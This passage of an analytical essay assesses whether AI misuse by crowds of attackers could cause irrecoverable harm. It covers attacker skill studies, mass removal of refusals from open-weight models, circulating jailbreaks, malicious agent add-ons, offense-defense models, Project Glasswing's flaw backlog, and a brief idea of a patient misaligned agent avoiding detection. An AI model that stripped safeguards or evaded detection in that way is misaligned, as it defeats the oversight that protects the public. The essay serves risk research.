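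The logs are biased because they come from people careless enough to leave them in public, so the most careful attackers are probably absent. Talos doesn't say how common each kind of user was. It also judged users' skill partly from the same logs that contained their results, so some link between skill and results was unavoidable. It did have separate signs of skill, such as people asking how to run the code a model had just written. Cisco also has a commercial interest, because it sells security products.

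### Why the studies seem to disagree

Hughes and colleagues studied crime forums and found that novices gained little from AI, and the Talos logs mostly support this finding. The banned accounts seem to contradict both, since people with little skill used Claude for nearly as many techniques as experts did and were not much less risky.

Different populations explain part of this. Hughes and colleagues studied what people chose to discuss, including many who were only curious or wanted company. The 832 had all gone far enough with an actual model to get banned and leave a detailed record. A forum sample could easily miss such a small group. If all 832 belonged to a forum population of 100,000 and posted as often as everyone else, a random sample of 300 threads would include only two or three of theirs, and those might be about something else.

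Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the studies measured. Guru and colleagues recorded what people used Claude for and how alarming those uses were. Hughes and colleagues looked for signs that AI had made people better at crime, and Talos could often see whether the tools worked. A novice who tried 16 techniques with Claude and succeeded at none would look like a broad and possibly dangerous user in the first study, but would appear to have gained little in the other two. If so, AI has narrowed the gap between novices and skilled attackers much more in what they attempt than in what they achieve.

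The sources also differ in date. The forum posts end in December 2025 and the banned accounts in March 2026, while Talos published its findings in August 2026. Hughes and colleagues write that from 2026 the criminal underground widely adopted "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain language and a model writes it, but that only people who were already skilled used it effectively. This matches the Talos logs and suggests that wider use alone hasn't closed the gap. The French-speaking operator and the bulk mailer may be early signs of a narrower change among people who lacked only programming skill. Anthropic could test this by reporting how many attacks succeeded at each skill level, which its scores and counts of techniques don't measure.

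## Whether attackers learn from one another

An attacker who lacks a skill can sometimes use the work of someone who has it, as the French-speaking operator in the Talos logs did by drawing on published research. If attackers regularly share what they find, a crowd of them can do things that no member could have worked out alone; otherwise, most of them will repeat one another's failures.

Suppose 1,000 methods might defeat a defence, only one works, and 100 attackers are each willing to try five. If they all try the same five obvious methods, they have a 0.5% chance of finding the one that works, the same as a single attacker. If they report their failures and divide the list between them, they cover 500 methods and have a 50% chance. Whoever finds the method can then share it with the other 99. Sharing saves even more effort when attackers can recognise partial progress, as in the ten-step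 task. But people have less reason to announce a failure than a success, so real attackers probably waste a good deal of effort on methods that others have already tried.

### Four channels

The easiest way for an attacker to learn from someone else is to try to reproduce a method that a security researcher or another attacker has published. Publication makes the method available to everyone at once, including defenders. The attacker has to supply whatever the author left out, which may be most of the work.

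Attackers can also buy a tool or a service. According to Hughes and colleagues, people first sold hacking tools that were hard to use, and others earned money by helping customers set them up. Sellers then found it more profitable to sell access to the tool and the help together as a service. Some groups now specialise in breaking into systems and others in renting out networks of infected machines. Some of the remaining work is so routine that low-paid employees with almost no technical skill can do it. A customer benefits from a discovery without understanding it, but has to wait for the seller to fix the product when a defence changes.

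A seller could therefore turn many separate attempts into a search for what works. If 1,000 customers each use a service five times, each learns little from five results, but the seller may see all 5,000 and can send a correction to every customer at once. It is unclear how often sellers do this. Hughes and colleagues imagine an extreme case, the "Stand-Alone Complex", in which one person buys software that automates the work of a whole criminal gang, but they found little evidence of anything so disruptive on the forums.

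An attacker who joins a community can show a failed attempt to an experienced member, who can explain what went wrong in a way a manual can't. In the hacker communities of the 1990s, beginners used other people's tools that they barely understood, and developed their own skills over time. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, examined three underground forums and found 32 listings about uncensored models, meaning models without effective safeguards. Experienced users there gave newcomers detailed instructions and scripts for building cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. The number of listings is small, but any number of people can follow one set of instructions. An early study by Shen and colleagues of jailbreak prompts circulating online found that only a few accounts kept improving them, so a community's progress may depend on a handful of its members.

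Downloading an altered model requires the least understanding. Companies usually train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests before releasing them, and other people then alter the models to remove the refusals. After one person has altered a model, others can download that version and start from it instead of repeating the work.

### Counting the altered models

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts models on Hugging Face whose refusals someone had deliberately removed. It found 3,471 original altered models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies that can run on ordinary computers. Until November 2025, about 89 new originals appeared each month. Then someone released a program that automated the removal of refusals, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. The number of accounts producing altered models grew from roughly 640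 to more than 1,055.

One of those accounts altered models from 72 families in 79 days. This is a clear case of retention, because the program preserves a method that its users can apply to new open-weight models.

Most people who alter models do not distribute copies of other people's models. About 61% of the producers published a single model, and only 24% also repackaged models. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies. The largest of them takes requests from users and has had about 3,000 public discussions with them. Spreading the models therefore depends on far fewer people than making them does, but removing those few accounts from Hugging Face may not stop the models from circulating. One of the three has disappeared from the site, along with its models, but 10a Labs reports that copies of them persist elsewhere.

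The number of people who use these models is harder to estimate. 10a Labs has no download figures, but Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models in 2025 and found that 25 had more than a million downloads each. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million, but it is an ordinary base model released without moderation, so its downloads are poor evidence of demand for altered models. The difference between their total and 10a Labs' total does not measure growth, because Lin and colleagues included any model that lacked safeguards, whereas 10a Labs looked for deliberate alterations. 10a Labs used a language model to classify what it found, with no human check, while Lin and colleagues checked a random sample of 84 of their models and confirmed that all were uncensored.

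Altered models don't always comply, either. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj of 8,608 uncensored models, which found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classed 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and judged that the rest could serve harmful or legitimate purposes. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began before the surge in altered models and more closely matched the spread of a service that made models easy to install. A single family of models, available on that service by default, powered 30% of the applications.

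These figures suggest that most of the variety never reaches the people who might misuse it. More than a thousand producers try different alterations, but application developers mostly take whatever is easiest to install. This fits the theory, which Hughes and colleagues take from research on innovation, that people often copy an early success instead of exploring.

### Add-ons for agents

An AI agent can load "skills", small add-ons that help it with particular tasks. The security company ESET examined 900,000 of them in public repositories, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026). During the first half of 2026, the number ESET considered suspicious rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000. The number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, which is about 0.3% of those it examined.

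An add-on could in principle give other attackers more than an ordinary hacking tool does, because the agent can carry out the procedure as well as supply the code. But ESET counted both add-ons offered to attackers and traps that criminals set for ordinary users. The traps steal from whoever installs them and don't pass techniques to other attackers. The fivefold rise is therefore good evidence that criminals have become interested in agents, but weaker evidence that they are sharing more with one another.

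### The progress curve

Counts of models and add-ons show what attackers can obtain, but not whether they get better at attacking. The physicist Neil Johnson tried to measure improvement among insurgents. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Pattern in escalations in insurgent and terrorist activity*, a paper in *Science*, report a simple pattern in the timing of fatal attacks in the provinces of Afghanistan and Iraq:

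T*ₙ* = T₁ × *n*^(−*b*)

T₁ is the number of days between the first two days on which insurgents in a province killed coalition soldiers. T*ₙ* is the *n*th such interval, and *b* measures how quickly the intervals shrink. If T₁ is 100 days and *b* is 0.5, the tenth interval is 100 ÷ √10, or about 32 days, and the hundredth is 100 ÷ √100, or 10 days. Researchers have long used the same curve to describe how factory workers and surgical teams get faster with practice.

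In a 2011 preprint, *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, the same researchers explain *b* as the outcome of a race between insurgents and the military. In their model, the interval between fatal days is inversely proportional to the insurgents' lead, so fatal days come more often when the lead is larger. After each fatal day, the insurgents may build on their success and the military may respond.

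If the military never adapts, the lead grows by the same amount each time, so it is proportional to *n* and *b* is 1. If the military quickly cancels every advance, the lead stays near zero and *b* is about 0. For the cases in between, the preprint's model is a coin toss after each fatal day, which adds one to the lead for heads and subtracts one for tails. The variance of the sum of *n* independent tosses is *n*, so the typical size of the lead is √*n* and *b* is 0.5. If the military gets ahead and stays there, the intervals lengthen and *b* is negative, as happened in Iraq from around the time of the American troop surge.

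The table shows how much this matters when T₁ is 100 days. The value of −0.5 is only an illustration.

| How the defender responds | *b* | Tenth interval | Hundredth interval | Time taken by 100 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not adapt | 1 | 10 days | 1 day | 1.4 years |
| Wins about half the rounds | 0.5 | 32 days | 10 days | 5 years |
| Keeps pace | 0 | 100 days | 100 days | 27 years |
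| Pulls ahead | −0.5 | 316 days | 1,000 days | 184 years |

A defender who learns can therefore make a large difference without stopping any particular attack. Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* reports two signs of such learning in the *Science* paper. Fatal attacks in the Afghan provinces of Kabul and Zabul came at a steady rate. Insurgents also gained an advantage more slowly with roadside bombs than with other attacks, which suggested that the military adapted better to the bombs.

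A *b* of 0.5 is not evidence that attackers learn from one another. In the coin-toss race, the insurgents keep any lead they gain but don't get better at extending it. *b* rises above 0.5 when one advance makes the next more likely, as we would expect if attackers built on each other's discoveries. The sample is also selective, because about half the provinces had too few fatal days to plot, so the curves describe places where the insurgents were doing fairly well.

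The preprint's evidence that insurgents shared tactics comes from comparing provinces. Those with a long first interval escalated faster, and the relationship was nearly linear: *b* ≈ 0.91 × log₁₀T₁ − 1.25. Provinces with similar curves were often far apart, which counts against simple contagion between neighbours. Johnson and colleagues suggest that insurgents everywhere faced the same military and copied tactics that had worked elsewhere.

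If the formula holds, every province reaches an interval of about 23 days by the 13th, whatever its first interval was. Copying could produce this convergence, but so could a common limit on how often anyone can attack, such as the number of convoys on the roads. Provinces that started slowly would then have steeper curves because their intervals had further to fall.

### More attackers or better ones

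Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, found a similar acceleration in 910 terrorist groups between 1968 and 2008. The median delay between attacks fell from 124 days after a group's first attack to 35 days by the 12th and 21 days by the 25th. They think learning played only a small part in this. In their model, each attack attracts recruits, who form new cells, and the cells plan their attacks in parallel. A group with ten cells that each need 100 days to prepare an attack will attack every ten days on average, even though no cell has become faster.

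If every attack brings in the same number of recruits, this model predicts a *b* of 1, and Clauset and Gleditsch estimated 1.0 ± 0.1. In a later version of their paper, they object that nobody has specified which real events move the two sides in Johnson's race, whereas researchers can measure a group's size. Groups' attacks did not become deadlier with experience. Their first deadly attacks killed 6.7 people on average, and deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 killed 5.1.

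*The Red Queen Goes to War* (The Monkey Cage, 2011), a political scientist's response to the *Science* paper, criticises the paper's data. Johnson and colleagues counted 440 fatal roadside bombings in Afghanistan, but international forces had recorded at least 21,000 bombs that exploded or were found before exploding, so the study covered about 2% of them. It left out the failures, which would have shown whether insurgents stopped repeating their mistakes. The response also criticises the paper for ignoring civilians, whose support both sides were competing for.

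Johnson told Scientific American that the approach might extend to cyber attacks. The same dispute would arise there, because AI-assisted attacks could increase just because more people attempt them, without anyone learning. One way to tell would be to compare attackers who start at different times. If newcomers learn from those before them, their first attacks should succeed more often, or come closer together, than earlier attackers' first attacks did. None of the studies of AI misuse described so far makes this comparison.

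Clauset and Gleditsch doubted that anyone could mass-produce even computer attacks without advances in general artificial intelligence, because people had to plan each one. Agents have weakened that constraint, as in the GTG-1002 case. A population of attackers could now follow Clauset and Gleditsch's curve by running more agents, without growing or learning.

### Plans and practice

A group may still have much to learn after it has the plans for a weapon. *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), a study of learning in terrorist groups by the research organisation RAND, describes how the Provisional IRA developed mortars. The IRA wanted them because security forces had fortified their bases against its usual weapons, and it reportedly drew on military reference books for designs. Its early shells flew off course or failed to explode, and some mortars killed the people firing them. The group's engineers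 studied these failures and changed the designs over many years. Late in its campaign, the IRA used mortars to attack the British prime minister's residence.

RAND divides this kind of learning into four processes: acquiring information, interpreting it, distributing it to the members who need it, and storing it so that it survives the loss of any one member. The IRA acquired the plans quickly but took much longer to interpret its failures. The plans were explicit knowledge, which can be written down and handed over. The IRA also needed tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill and judgement that are hard to transfer. RAND adds that a group watching another group's attacks usually sees only the results, which may not be enough to reproduce the attacks.

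A crowd of misusers would find all four processes harder than the IRA did. The IRA's engineers shared a goal with the people firing the mortars and could find out why a shell had failed. Someone who posts a method on a forum may never hear what happened to those who tried it. RAND chose its five case studies partly for their reputation for innovation, so they show what a terrorist group can learn rather than what most groups do learn. In Clauset and Gleditsch's data, only 23% of groups carried out more than ten attacks.

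### Reasons to keep quiet

People who discover a method of attack often lose by sharing it. Suppose a fraud earns $1,000 a day and lasts 100 days if one person uses it quietly, but only five days if everyone uses it, because the banks notice. Its inventor makes $100,000 by keeping quiet and $5,000 by posting it. The more a method is worth, the more its inventor loses by giving it away, so the methods people share freely will tend to be old or not very profitable. Payment or admiration can still make sharing worthwhile, and so can commitment to a cause, because someone who wants the harm for its own sake gains when others copy the method.

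Hughes and colleagues point out that criminals have no institutions to protect a new idea from competitors. Buyers also have reason to be cautious, because a seller may cheat them, as the resellers of Claude access in Anthropic's report did. Similarly, a free agent add-on that an attacker downloads may be one of the traps. When buyers can't tell honest sellers of criminal tools from frauds, the honest sellers lose business and useful discoveries spread more slowly.

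Police also make it harder for attackers to learn from one another. RAND points out that a terrorist group can protect its knowledge by sharing it with more members, but doing so makes it easier for the authorities to intercept messages or infiltrate the group. A group that limits its knowledge to two people is safer from informers but loses that knowledge if both are arrested. Open forums avoid this loss because thousands of people can save a copy of a post, but police can read the post too.

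Jailbreaks for commercial models already stop working quickly, and sharing them widely probably makes them fail sooner, because the company that sells the model can read the posts too. Altered open-weight models are an exception, because nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. Whoever altered the model therefore loses nothing by advertising it. This may be one reason why altered models circulate openly on a public website while valuable methods of attacking banks do not.

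### What can be copied

Code, settings and altered models spread most easily between attackers, because a copy works as well as the original on any suitable computer and its user doesn't need to know why it works. The ability to repair or improve a tool spreads much less easily, as the unsophisticated users in the Talos logs showed. When a defence changes, people like them have to wait for someone more skilled to release a new version.

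Hands-on skill is the hardest kind of knowledge to pass on, as the IRA's mortars showed, and AI may help less with it than with software. An agent can run a program, read the error message and try again, so it can supply some of the practical judgement that a novice programmer lacks. For physical work, a model can explain a procedure and suggest what went wrong, but it depends on the user to notice the problem and describe it accurately, which beginners often do badly. A crowd is therefore much more likely to develop shared hacking tools than a shared ability to do difficult laboratory work.

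Even in software, the crowd seems to depend on fairly few people for new versions. A few accounts kept improving jailbreak prompts, three made most of the copies of altered models, and each criminal service relies on its seller for updates. Arresting such people could considerably slow the crowd's response to new defences, but it would not remove what they had already released. Customers who had downloaded a tool could keep using the last version for as long as it worked.

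## Whether defenders adapt faster than attackers

Attackers who share a tool can use it only until defenders fix the flaw it exploits. A search for flaws therefore threatens recovery only if attackers find them faster than defenders fix them. Suppose attackers find four usable flaws a month and each stays open for three months. On average, they will have 4 × 3 = 12 flaws to use at any time. If AI lets them find flaws ten times as fast and defenders don't speed up, that number rises to 120. If defenders also speed up, fixing each flaw in nine days instead of three months, it stays at 12.

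This calculation applies to harms that people can recover from, such as a theft or an outage. If a single use of a flaw would cause irreversible harm, defenders have to fix it before anyone uses it.

### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask who gains when attackers and defenders both put more effort into a conflict. One of their examples is the search for zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users don't. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, each at random, and nobody adds new ones. The expected number of zero days is then

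*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

which is the number the attackers find, multiplied by the share the defenders missed. The table uses a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defenders miss | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 25 | 75% | 19 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 75 | 25% | 19 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they seldom find the same ones, so extra effort by both sides mostly gives attackers more to use. As effort keeps growing, defenders find so many of the flaws that few are left for attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall does little good because an invader can go around it, as Germany did in 1940 when it avoided France's fortifications on the Maginot Line.

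The formula also implies a limit on what a crowd can add. If misusers find all 100 flaws and defenders find 90, there are ten zero-days, and another million misusers can't raise that number. Against a very large crowd, the number of zero-days depends only on how many flaws the defenders miss.

In some kinds of conflict, more effort on both sides keeps favouring the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a model of missile defence in which each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting its target. If that chance is 80%, an average of two missiles get through when ten face ten interceptors, and 200 get through when 1,000 face 1,000. The attacker keeps gaining unless defenders can fill the sky with interceptors, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt. They leave attacks with pathogens for others to study. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that biology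 may be similar, since even a very good protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

Even for software, the model makes generous assumptions about defenders. Programmers keep adding new flaws, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers add them to reach the bottom of the table. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that lag behind in security, points out that the result also assumes defenders invest. The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it, although somebody still has to fix it. If defenders find 90 of 100 flaws but fix only ten, attackers who find 90 can expect 81 usable ones instead of nine.

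### Testing that helps both sides

The security engineer Ross Anderson reached a related result in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, which uses the theory of software reliability to consider whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers more than defenders. After *t* hours of testing and repair, testers have fixed nearly all the bugs that cause a failure much more often than once in *t* hours, and much rarer bugs hardly ever appear. Most of the remaining failures come from bugs in between, and the overall failure rate is about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with.

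The formula follows from the distribution of bugs in Anderson's model, where the density of bugs that cause *ε* failures an hour is *K*/*ε*. Each such bug escapes *t* hours of testing with probability e^(−*εt*). Multiplying the density by the failure rate and this probability gives *K*e^(−*εt*), and integrating over all values of *ε* gives *K*/*t*.

Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug *λ* times harder to find. If testers had the code and attackers don't, attackers succeed at a rate of *K*/(*λt*). But if the testers also worked without the code, their *t* hours count as only *t*/*λ* hours with it. The rate is then *K*/(*λ* × *t*/*λ*), and *λ* cancels out to give *K*/*t* again. An AI tool that made bugs ten times easier to find would also leave the rate unchanged, provided both sides had always had it.

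When such a tool arrives, though, defenders have done all their testing without it. Attackers who have the tool can find flaws at a rate of 10*K*/*t*, and the same number of testers would need another 0.9*t* hours with the tool to bring the rate back to *K*/*t*. For a program that has been tested for ten years, that is nine more years. A company can shorten this by running many copies of the tool at once, but an attacker can run many copies too. This calculation, which is not Anderson's, is a good argument for giving defenders a new tool first.

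Anderson's equivalence also assumes that developers fix bugs as soon as anyone finds them. He cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them. Customers also put off installing updates, sometimes sensibly, because an update can stop a critical system from working. When he wrote, most network attacks used flaws that already had a patch.

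He also shows that attackers have the advantage when a program contains many rare bugs. If it has a million bugs, each turning up once in a billion hours, an attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who has searched for a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of having found that bug.

Attackers can also make progress suddenly. Banks used specialised processors to protect the PINs of cash machine cards for about 20 years before anyone published an attack on them, mostly because few outsiders paid them any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, people soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

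### Many pairs of eyes

Companies have tried to recruit their own crowd through bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied 35 public bounty programmes on the platform HackerOne in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016). The number of bugs found grew roughly as *h*^1.10, where *h* is the number of researchers taking part, so ten times as many researchers found about 12.6 times as many bugs.

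Individual researchers ran out of bugs to find much sooner than the crowd did. The number of bugs each researcher found in a programme followed a power law, with *a* equal to about 1.6 in the notation used earlier for skill, but only up to a ceiling. Maillart and colleagues attribute this to differences in people's skills and habits of thought. Each person finds the bugs that suit their approach and then struggles to find more, while a less talented newcomer with a different approach may find one quickly. An expert can therefore miss flaws that many ordinary searchers together find.

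The study shows that one expert seldom finds every bug in a program. It doesn't prove that adding people causes the extra finds, because programmes with more bugs or higher rewards probably attract more researchers. Rewards rose as researchers found more bugs in a programme, but the chance of another find fell faster, so the paid researchers moved to newer programmes. They would have little reason to search old hospital software.

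A crowd of misusers has the same variety of skills as the crowd in a bounty programme, and can benefit from it equally. But a bounty programme sends everything its crowd finds to the company that can fix it, whereas misusers often keep their discoveries to themselves. On the other hand, the company needs to fix nearly every serious flaw, while a misuser may need only one. If both crowds come to rely on the same few AI models, each will lose some of its variety. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this would favour defenders, because a flaw that both sides find is no longer a zero day.

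### What a repair has to reach

How quickly defenders can respond depends a good deal on what they have to repair. When someone misuses a hosted model, each attempt passes through the company's own servers, so the company can study it, ban the account and change its filters for every customer at once. The short life of most jailbreaks and the closing of GTG-1002's accounts suggest that these responses take days or weeks.

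An open-weight model allows none of this, because nobody can monitor or recall the downloaded copies. Once the model can help with a particular kind of attack, defenders have to stop that attack somewhere else, such as at the victim's computer or at a company that sells laboratory materials.

Critical infrastructure is often slow to fix. To remove a flaw in the software of a power grid, the developer has to write a patch, and every operator then has to test and install it without interrupting the supply. Hospitals face a similar problem with machines that patients depend on. Anthropic's disclosure rules allow for this, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). From January 2027, Anthropic will give developers 30 days to fix a serious flaw it reports before making the flaw public, down from 90. For critical infrastructure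 and other software that is hard to update, it will agree a separate timetable with the developer.

### The exposure window

The time available to these slow defenders depends on how far widely available models trail the best ones. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate a lag of a few months at most. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip at home only a couple of years later. These are estimates of different delays. A misuser who can rent computing power only has to wait until somebody releases an open-weight model with the capability, not until it fits on a home computer. A model can also catch up in general ability while still trailing in a dangerous speciality, or the reverse.

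Suppose a capability becomes widely available four months after it first appears, and defences against it are ready after 12 months. Attackers then have an exposure window of 12 − 4 = 8 months. The next table, also with invented figures, shows what happens if a company or government delays the spread by another six months.

| Defender | Months needed to adapt | Window if the capability spreads after 4 months | Window if it spreads after 10 months |
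|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 1 | None | None |
| Ordinary company | 12 | 8 months | 2 months |
| Hospital with old equipment | 30 | 26 months | 20 months |

The delay shortens the ordinary company's window by three-quarters but the hospital's by less than a quarter. An average across all defenders would hide this difference, which matters because attackers can choose to target the hospital.

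Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period before a capability spreads. She distinguishes rules for the most advanced models, whatever those can do at the time, from rules meant to keep a fixed capability out of reach, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, she doubts that the second kind can work for long, because the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. She argues that governments should use the buffer to prepare instead.

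Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new models private for a while before anyone releases an open equivalent, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that defenders start sooner. In the example above, starting six months earlier helps as much as delaying the spread by six months. Toner also warns that the buffer may be too short. Someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would eliminate the buffer and make the ordinary company's window the full 12 months.

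*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" for anything that reduces the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent. It divides adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against it when it happens, and remedying the damage. Toner's suggestions for biology include all three: screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop an attacker from getting started, stockpiled protective equipment would slow an outbreak, and factories able to scale up treatments quickly would help people who fell ill. The recoverability argument relies heavily on remedies. If a harm could not be remedied, society would have to rely on avoidance and defence alone.

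### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use such a buffer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June.

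Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, states that partners using the model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with help from an earlier Claude model. In October, CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* put the partners' total for April to July at 129,000 verified flaws, based on a survey of some partners.

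Repair has been much slower. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, and they had patched 75, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The share patched should have risen later, because many of the reports were recent and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Companies working on their own code were faster, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available Claude model. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches in total by October. That is about 7% of the flaws found, if each patch fixes one.

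Outsiders have been more critical. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings by Anthropic, 217 of which were marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Nearly 12,000 of the findings but only 15 of the fixes had been added since September. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reported the count as the result of the whole project, though it appears to cover only Anthropic's scans of open-source software and to omit what partners fixed in their own software.

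The 217 is also a poor measure of how willing maintainers are to fix flaws, because most of them hadn't heard about the flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found in September that fewer than 10% of the findings had reached a maintainer, and that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes when its ledger showed 202. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier, who has no such product to sell, also distrusts the data and objects that Anthropic won't release the details.

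All these counts show that finding flaws has become easy compared with fixing them. This weakens the benefit that defenders should get when both sides' tools find the same flaws. Anthropic shortened its deadlines because it increasingly sees one model rediscover flaws that another has already found. Rediscovery is worthless to an attacker once the defender has fixed the flaw, but the attacker can use it while the report is still waiting for a volunteer to read it. Publishing after 30 days puts pressure on slow developers, but it also shows attackers how to get into any system whose owner hasn't installed the patch.

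So far there is little sign that attackers have exploited this backlog. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. That is encouraging, but the count excludes unpublished flaws and attacks nobody has noticed.

### Attackers who give themselves away

Human attackers reveal themselves by trying, a weakness that a patient misaligned agent might avoid. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models this with attackers who learn and who must each get through several defences. A defence that an attacker has beaten stays beaten for that attacker, but every failed attempt risks detection, and defenders who detect an attacker repair everything.

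In Lohn's main example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences. Each attempt on a defence has a 5% chance of beating it, and each failure has a 5% chance of giving the attacker away. An attacker fails an average of 19 times before beating each defence, or 285 times across all 15, and the chance of escaping detection 285 times is about one in 2.2 million. Lohn concludes that the chance of even one of the 100,000 getting through is under 5%.

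This understates the danger because it assumes every attacker has average luck. Some will beat the defences in far fewer attempts, and in a large crowd they matter most. If the number of failures varies as the model's own probabilities imply, each attacker has about a one in 22,000 chance of success, and four or five of the 100,000 should get through. Lohn's broader point still holds. Each extra defence roughly halves the number who succeed, so 22 defences would bring the chance that anyone succeeds back to about 4%, and one more would offset a doubling of the crowd.

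The model also leaves out two effects, one that would favor attackers and one that would favor defenders. Its attackers don't share what they learn, so they may be weaker than a real crowd. And when defenders catch one attacker and repair a flaw, the repair doesn't hinder the other attackers, whereas in practice a patch would stop everyone who relied on that flaw.

The outcome depends on the risk of detection, which the most skilled attackers work hardest to reduce. If that risk falls from 5% to 1% per failure, about 2,200 of the 100,000 get past even 22 defences. Lohn notes that attackers often move slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alerts. Garfinkel and Dafoe write that governments and criminal groups are also thought to stockpile zero days, and the Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility used four of them against Windows. Such attackers make the fewest visible attempts. If 10,000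 ordinary misusers make 100 visible attempts each and ten highly skilled ones make one each, the skilled ones account for ten of about a million attempts. Defenders who fix whatever appears most often in their records would rarely reach the methods those ten use.

Practising in private doesn't always hide an attacker. No victim could monitor the Changsha group's laboratory tests, but its agents ran on Anthropic's servers, where the company could see them. Defenders can fix a flaw that such a group is saving for later, but they have to find it themselves and get the patch installed before the group uses the flaw.

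## Whether misusers aim at irrecoverable harm and could cause it

Misusers with a range of motives depend on a working society. Fraudsters need banks, and spammers need search engines. Forum members who want status need other members to admire them, and a stalker needs the victim's phone to stay connected. Spies need a government that can act on what they steal, and propagandists need an audience.

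Most misusers therefore fail the test's fifth condition, which is having a goal that irrecoverable harm would serve. But people who want society to survive can still endanger it, because each person's share of the risk may be too small to give them a reason to stop. Suppose 100,000 fraudsters each earn $50,000 a year from a payment system, and each one's frauds add one in ten million to the chance that the system collapses for good that year. Together they add one percentage point. If a collapse would cost each of them $500,000 in future earnings, a fraudster who stopped for the year would give up $50,000 to avoid an expected loss of five cents.

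### Who would push the button

In *Agential Risks* (2016), the philosopher Torres asks who would deliberately press a "doomsday button" if everyone on Earth had one. Such a person would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die too, which excludes most states and political terrorists. Even suicide bombers usually die for a group they want to survive. In *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), Torres points out that the IRA could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity.

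A permanent collapse of civilisation is also irrecoverable, and someone could want that while hoping to survive it. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to bring down industrial society, and Torres thinks he would probably have pressed a button that did so. The others on Torres's list include apocalyptic believers, environmentalists who think other species would be better off without people, and individuals with private grievances, who Torres suspects are the largest group. Torres's model for this last group is the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999, killing 13 people and planting bombs that could have killed hundreds. Torres infers that they would have pressed the button, but this is a guess, since hating one's school does not imply wanting everyone dead. Torres also found no notable group that had wanted both to die and to kill everyone else.

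Kallenborn and Ackerman (*Existential Terrorism*, 2023) think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity, a much weaker claim than Bostrom's guess of more than one destructive person in a million. They are somewhat reassured by how hard it would be to act alone. A group has a better chance than an individual, but its members must share the aim, and few ideologies support it. Recruiting also risks exposure. If someone has to approach 20 people to find a few partners, and each has a 10% chance of going to the police, the chance that nobody does is only 12%.

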